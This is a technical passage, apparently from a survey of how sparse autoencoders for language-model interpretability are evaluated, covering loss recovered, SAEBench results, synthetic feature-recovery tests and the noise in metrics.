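Leaving out the first position doesn't solve the problem for every model. In Llama-3.1-8B it reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%. Anyone using variance explained should therefore compute w for the tokens in the test, which takes little work once the activations are stored.

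### Accuracy on tasks, and damage by domain

Task accuracy has a natural zero point, which is the accuracy of random guessing. An evaluator can splice in the SAE, run a benchmark and calculate

share of ability kept = (accuracy with SAE − chance) / (accuracy without − chance)

If a model scores 70% on four-option questions and falls to 60% with the SAE in place, it keeps (60 − 25) / (70 − 25), or 78%, of its advantage over guessing. This calculation doesn't require ablation, and readers can understand the result without knowing what a nat is.

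Measuring task accuracy is the most direct way to find damage that the average loss dilutes. In the earlier example of a model with 1,000 pieces of specialised knowledge, losing all of them raised the average loss by only 0.3 nats, but accuracy on a quiz about them would fall to chance. The quiz has to cover the right subject, though, and nobody can test everything a large model knows.

Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in probability that leave the chosen answer the same. On a two-option question, if the probability of the right answer drops from 90% to 55%, the model is still marked correct, although its loss on that answer has risen by 0.49 nats.

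Small benchmarks are noisy as well. Suppose that on 1,000 questions the SAE turns 40 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8. The evaluator should report both counts, because the net change doesn't show that 60 answers changed.

Few SAE papers seem to report benchmark accuracy under splicing. Jin and colleagues use seven measures in their main evaluation, but not this one. More often, researchers use tasks to test individual latents. Delisle and Tan, for example, built 32,000 prompts to test whether changing a few latents could switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". Their edits left the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so the later layers still received everything the SAE had missed. The same prompts could serve as a splicing test if the evaluator removed that error and checked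 whether the model still chose the right verb.

An easier alternative is to break the loss down by domain, which needs only text. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, tested SAEs for GPT-2 on general web text and on biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Their SAE divides its latents into groups and uses only a few groups per token. On the biomedical text, it had the lowest squared error in nearly every setting, but its loss recovered was only comparable to that of a TopK SAE that used the same amount of compute, slightly lower with four or fewer active latents and higher with eight or more.

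Here again, squared error and loss give different estimates of how much better one SAE is than another. The result is weaker evidence about specialised knowledge, because GPT-2 presumably encodes little advanced biomedical knowledge that an SAE could damage. Testing a stronger model would be more informative.

Comparisons between domains should use the raw loss increase, because the percentage of loss recovered favours the domain that the model predicts best. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 nat on code and 3 nats on prose, and zeroing the residual stream raises both to 12.45 nats. An SAE that adds 0.3 nats in each domain scores 97.4% on code and 96.8% on prose, even though it raises the loss by 30% on code and only 10% on prose.

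### What recent papers report

Loss recovered is still commonly measured against zero ablation. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes a method that forces each latent's encoder and decoder directions to agree. Its main measures of reconstruction are variance explained and loss recovered with a zero-ablation baseline. The paper compares SAEs at fixed sites in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, so the baseline doesn't affect how they rank on loss recovered.

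| Source | Measures of fidelity |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Squared error; "Loss Recovered" |
| Brzozowski and Chung | Variance explained; loss recovered against zeros |
| Jin and colleagues | Loss recovered and KL score, both against zeros |
| *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* | Loss recovered against zeros; error relative to the activation's length |
| He and colleagues | Loss increase; variance explained |
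| Delisle and Tan | Loss increase with the clean loss; variance explained, in total and outside the dominant direction |

Similar names can refer to different quantities. He and colleagues call the loss increase "delta LM loss" and list it among their "model-level recovery metrics", although it involves no ablated baseline and a lower value is better. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* divides the length of the error vector by the length of the activation rather than by the activation's distance from the mean, so reproducing the mean also improves an SAE's score.

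*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* tests SAEs in which each latent can write to only a few coordinates of the stream. Its headline result is that one for Qwen2.5-3B retains "84% of dense CE-loss recovered". This figure is the restricted SAE's loss recovered divided by that of an ordinary SAE, but it is easy to misread as loss recovered itself, and the paper's list of contributions shortens it to recovering 84% of the loss. If the ordinary SAE scored 98%, the restricted one would score 82%. With a loss-recovered denominator of 9.5 nats, that is a loss increase of about 1.7 nats, which multiplies perplexity by more than five.

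Percentage improvements are similarly ambiguous. Xu and colleagues write that one component of their design improved loss recovered by 1.75% in one setting, which could mean 1.75 percentage points or 1.75% of the earlier score. The two are almost the same when the earlier score is near 100%, but not when it is low.

### Turning a published score back into nats

A reader who has only a percentage can often estimate the loss increase behind it:

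1. Check that the score is loss recovered against zero ablation of the residual stream. The method doesn't work for a KL score, a score against mean ablation, or a ratio between two SAEs' scores.
2. Find L_clean. If the paper doesn't give it, run the model on similar text or borrow a value from another paper.
3. Find L_zero. If it isn't given and the model has no biases, use ln V, the loss of a uniform guess over its vocabulary of V tokens.
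4. Calculate (1 − score) × (L_zero − L_clean).
5. Repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest scores that would round to the published one.

The Gemma-2-2B SAE on Neuronpedia can be used to check this estimate, because its true loss increase is known to be about 0.11 nats. Suppose the page had listed only the rounded score of 0.99 and a clean loss of 2.94. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so ln V is 12.45, and the estimated loss increase is 0.01 × (12.45 − 2.94), or 0.095 nats. Rounding alone means the increase could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.14 nats.

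The choice of L_clean makes little difference. Delisle and Tan measured it at 3.11 nats for the same model on Wikipedia text, and using that value gives 0.093. The number of digits in the score matters far more, because their two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B would both score 99.1% on this scale, even though their loss increases differ (0.089 and 0.084 nats).

The estimate fails when L_zero isn't close to ln V. The table shows the estimate for four SAEs from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who measured the loss increases directly.

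| Site | Score | Estimate using ln V (nats) | Measured loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, stream after block 20 | 95.09% | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-2.8B, stream after block 28 | 95.09% | 0.43 | 1.27 |
| Gemma-7B, stream after block 13 | 98.3% | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-7B, MLP output of block 13 | 33% | 6.6 | 0.03 |

Pythia has biases, so its L_zero is close to ln V after block 20 only by chance, and is far higher after block 28. The same caution applies to Qwen-2.5 models, which have biases in their attention layers. Gemma-7B's L_zero was also well above ln V at this depth. The recipe is useless at the MLP output, because zeroing barely raises the loss there.

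At the nine residual-stream sites in these two models, L_zero was never more than about 0.4 nats below ln V, but it was sometimes more than 15 nats above it. An estimate based on ln V is therefore unlikely to overstate the damage by much, but the true damage may be several times larger. If the model's weights are public and the paper describes the text it used and how it treated special tokens, a reader can zero the stream and measure L_zero instead of estimating it.

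## Does a more faithful autoencoder find better features?

A more faithful autoencoder does not reliably find better features. In the largest comparison so far, the least faithful design also did badly on most tests of its features. But among better SAEs, changes that raise fidelity can make the features worse. Feature quality is also harder to measure than fidelity, and some of the usual tests give high scores to SAEs that are partly random or deliberately broken.

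### Perfect scores for useless dictionaries

An SAE can score 100% on loss recovered by copying the activation one coordinate at a time. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so 4,608 latents are enough, one for each coordinate's positive values and one for its negative values. This SAE explains nothing, because the coordinates are arbitrary and each one mixes many features. Karvonen and colleagues include a similar case in their SAEBench charts. They use principal component analysis (PCA), which rotates the coordinates so that the first few capture as much variance as possible, and treat each rotated coordinate as a latent. The reconstruction is perfect, but nearly every latent is active on every token.

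A limit on L0 rules out this kind of copying, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could be perfectly faithful with one active latent per token and still give no insight into the model. It could have a separate latent for every activation vector the model produces, with that vector as its decoder direction. Knowing which latent fired would then tell us only which vector had occurred.

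Real SAEs are far from both extremes, but optimizing fidelity at a fixed L0 can still favor bad features. Suppose one latent fires on words that start with S and another fires on the word "short". Both should fire on "short", but the SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leave the other one off. This gives the same reconstruction with one fewer active latent, so the SAE can use another latent to reduce its remaining error. The result is called feature absorption, and it leaves the "starts with S" latent with an exception that nobody would guess from the other words it fires on.

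### More faithful SAEs with worse features

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from about 20 to 1,000, and scored them on eight measures. The last column of the table shows where the nested Matryoshka SAEs did best among the seven designs. That column covers the widest SAEs for Gemma-2-2B at L0 values of roughly 40 to 200.

| Measure | What it tests | Matryoshka best? |
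|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text with the SAE spliced in | No |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict where it fires | No |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can identify a concept, such as a profession | Best or nearly |
| Feature absorption | How often latents for a word's first letter miss words they should cover | Yes |
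| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact about a city or person without changing others | Yes |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one category harms only that category's classifier | Yes |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge but little else | No |

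Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered at L0 values below 100. Their lower fidelity may result from the nested training, in which the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activations by itself. This presumably favours general latents without arbitrary exceptions over the most efficient use of each latent.

The effect of width is clearer evidence because it doesn't involve a change of design. Increasing the width from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally raised loss recovered for every design, but it also worsened absorption for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR scores also fell for most designs. Karvonen and colleagues found the same pattern in the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents. Increasing L0 also raises fidelity, but it reduces absorption and improves the RAVEL and TPP scores, while automated interpretability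 is often better at low L0. Whether greater fidelity comes with better features therefore depends partly on what raised it.

SAEBench shows that choosing the SAE with the highest loss recovered can mean choosing one with worse features, but that doesn't make fidelity irrelevant. The ReLU SAE, the oldest of the seven designs, had the lowest loss recovered and scored worst on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. Matryoshka SAEs were only slightly less faithful than the leaders, so their success doesn't show that an SAE can have good features despite very low fidelity. Their advantage on SCR also disappeared in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts poorly.

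### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial activations made from known features. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so a perfect match was possible.

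When all features were equally common, three of the four designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features, with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Part of the reason is that the rarest half of the features account for less than 1% of all feature activity, so an SAE can miss them with almost no effect on variance explained.

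An SAE that explains 67% or 71% of the variance isn't especially faithful, so these tests provide little evidence about SAEs with very high fidelity. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. In the table, "match" is the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

| Design | Variance explained, L0 of 20 | Match, L0 of 20 | Variance explained, L0 of 100 | Match, L0 of 100 |
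|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.7% | 0.644 | 94.7% | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 84.4% | 0.441 | 88.9% | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 79.9% | 0.322 | 89.1% | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 77.3% | 0.309 | 84.0% | 0.375 |

Korznikov and colleagues say these results confirm that an SAE can explain much of the variance but recover the true features poorly. The individual scores support this, but fidelity seems more useful for ranking designs at the same L0. At an L0 of 20, designs that explain more variance have latents that match the true features better. The same is true at an L0 of 100, except for a near-tie between JumpReLU and BatchTopK. The relationship does not hold across different L0s. TopK at an L0 of 20 and BatchTopK at an L0 of 100 explain almost the same variance, but their match scores are 0.644 and 0.489. Matryoshka SAEs come last on this benchmark, so the design that finds the best features here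 differs from the one on SAEBench.

### Partly random SAEs on real models

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training they restricted. One had fixed random decoder directions, and another had fixed random encoder directions. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

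| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests don't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

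Random directions can reconstruct activations fairly well because there are so many of them. For any vector in 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.09. Subtracting the part of the vector along that direction removes about 0.8% of its squared length. An ideal encoder that repeated this 160 times would remove about 70%, without a single meaningful direction. An SAE's encoder has to choose all its latents at once, so it does worse. With uniformly random decoder directions, the measured figure was 43%. (The random decoder in the table does better because its directions follow the covariance of real activations.)

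The soft-frozen SAE can still partly learn real features, because a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE's high scores could therefore come from these partly learned features. The SAE with a fully random decoder is a better test of whether the directions matter, although it could still learn when each latent should fire. It did much worse on RAVEL but only slightly worse on sparse probing.

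Korznikov and colleagues plot the CE loss for these SAEs but don't list the values. They describe the damage from freezing the encoder or decoder as modest, and say that the soft-frozen SAE matched or sometimes beat a fully trained ReLU SAE. ReLU SAEs are a weak baseline, because they had the lowest loss recovered in SAEBench. A "modest" rise in loss can also correspond to a large cut in equivalent compute, so the comparison doesn't show that partly random SAEs are nearly as faithful as good ones.

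Reconstruction distinguished trained SAEs from partly random ones more consistently than the feature tests did. Across two designs and three sites in two models, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It was significantly better on sparse probing in 21 of them and on RAVEL in 20.

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-1B with random weights. Their automated interpretability scores were only slightly lower than those of SAEs for the trained model, although the random model had learned nothing. The SAEs for the trained model had much higher KL scores against zero ablation but also higher KL divergence, so the percentage and the raw figure again rank the SAEs in opposite orders. Zero ablation presumably changes a random model's predictions very little, which makes the score's denominator small.

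### How large must a difference be?

Chanin tested six of the feature measures available in SAEBench in three ways:

1. He scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, to see how much the result varied by chance.
2. He scored 35 SAEs on synthetic data with known features, to see whether better SAEs got higher scores.
3. He scored SAEs repeatedly during training, to see whether the scores improved and whether they separated the SAEs by more than they fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next.

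Loss recovered was not one of the six, and the synthetic test couldn't include it because synthetic activations don't come from a model that predicts text. But Chanin used CE loss as a reference in the third test, where it separated the SAEs more clearly than any of the feature measures.

In the table, the signal-to-noise ratio is the spread between four clearly different SAEs divided by the typical fluctuation between checkpoints. The smallest reliable difference is for comparing two SAEs scored once each. The sae-probes version of sparse probing uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

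| Measure | Smallest reliable difference | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Not tested | 14.2 |
| CE loss | Not tested | 8.4 |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.004 | 5.4–6.6 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.035 | 4.2 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.031 | 3.5–3.9 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.083 | 3.0–3.9 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.004 | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | 1.8 |

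Loss recovered has the same signal-to-noise ratio as CE loss, because at a fixed site it only rescales CE loss. The ratio of 8.4 comes from comparing BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at two values of L0. Chanin also compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested dictionaries they used per training step. The choice among these SAEs accounted for 16% of the variation in CE loss, compared with 39% for squared error. The training seed accounted for another 12% of the variation in CE loss, and the rest came from changes between checkpoints, some of which were real improvement. A single small difference in loss recovered between two similar SAEs is therefore weak evidence that one training method is better.

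Chanin's method for finding the smallest reliable difference would also work for loss recovered:

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

Here s is the standard deviation over five repeated scores of one SAE. The √2 accounts for noise in both SAEs' scores, and 2.78 is the 95% threshold when s comes from five runs. Suppose scoring an SAE on five different samples of text gave a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points. Two SAEs would then have to differ by about 0.08 points, which is 0.0075 nats at the Gemma-2-2B site. Rounding the losses to bfloat16, with steps of 0.016 nats, would hide a difference that small. The formula covers only the noise in scoring. To show that one training method is better than another, a researcher has to train several SAEs with each.

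SCR and TPP failed more than one of the tests. A perfect SAE built from the true synthetic features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell during training, even as reconstruction improved. TPP with 10 latents had almost no correlation with how well the latents matched the true features. Chanin recommends dropping both measures, which would remove two of the five on which Matryoshka SAEs led. They still lead on absorption, but Chanin did not test that measure.

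He also broke an SAE on purpose by shuffling its decoder directions, so that each latent wrote another latent's direction. The sparse probing score only fell from 0.858 to 0.857, and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790, because both tests depend only on when latents fire. The score on RAVEL, which edits the model through the decoder, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Loss recovered should also expose the fault, because the shuffled SAE's reconstructions would be nonsense.

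### Can an unfaithful SAE still be useful?

When they first released SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues argued that researchers should judge SAEs by their performance on downstream tasks, which they called "a robust signal of usefulness". On this view, a large compute penalty needn't matter. Someone who wants to stop a classifier from relying on gender needs good latents for gender, whether or not the SAE has also captured chess openings or Portuguese grammar. An SAE could contain those latents even if using it raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute.

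Researchers can also keep the SAE's errors from interfering with the task. For SCR and TPP, Karvonen and colleagues change the chosen latents and then add the original reconstruction error back, so whatever the SAE missed stays in place. These scores can therefore be high even if splicing in the SAE by itself would badly damage the model. (For RAVEL they leave the error out, because adding it back often lowered the score by about 0.02.)

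Usefulness is also a demanding standard, and so far SAEs often fall short of it. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks. On RAVEL, a method trained specifically for the task scored 0.87, while the Gemma Scope SAEs that Chanin tested scored about 0.70. Chanin also cites studies in which logistic regression detected concepts better than SAE latents did, and prompting steered a model's behaviour better than SAEs did. Low fidelity might explain some of these failures, but a simple method can win just because it trains on labelled examples of the concept.

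Fidelity matters more when someone claims to have explained a whole computation. Suppose a model answers a medical question correctly but gets it wrong with an SAE spliced in. The latents may still contain much of the relevant information, since part of the damage can come from the form of the reconstruction. But an explanation that uses only the latents and their decoder directions describes a process that gives the wrong answer, so it can't fully explain why the original model got it right. This kind of explanation requires high fidelity on the behaviour in question, which a good average over web text doesn't guarantee.

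Claims that something is absent from a model need even more care. A latent that reliably fires on hazardous biology and changes the model's answers is good evidence that the model represents the subject, even if the rest of the SAE is poor. Failing to find such a latent is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because an unfaithful SAE may have missed the feature. The synthetic SAEs lost almost no variance by ignoring the rarest half of the features, so a faithful SAE may also miss a feature if it is rare.
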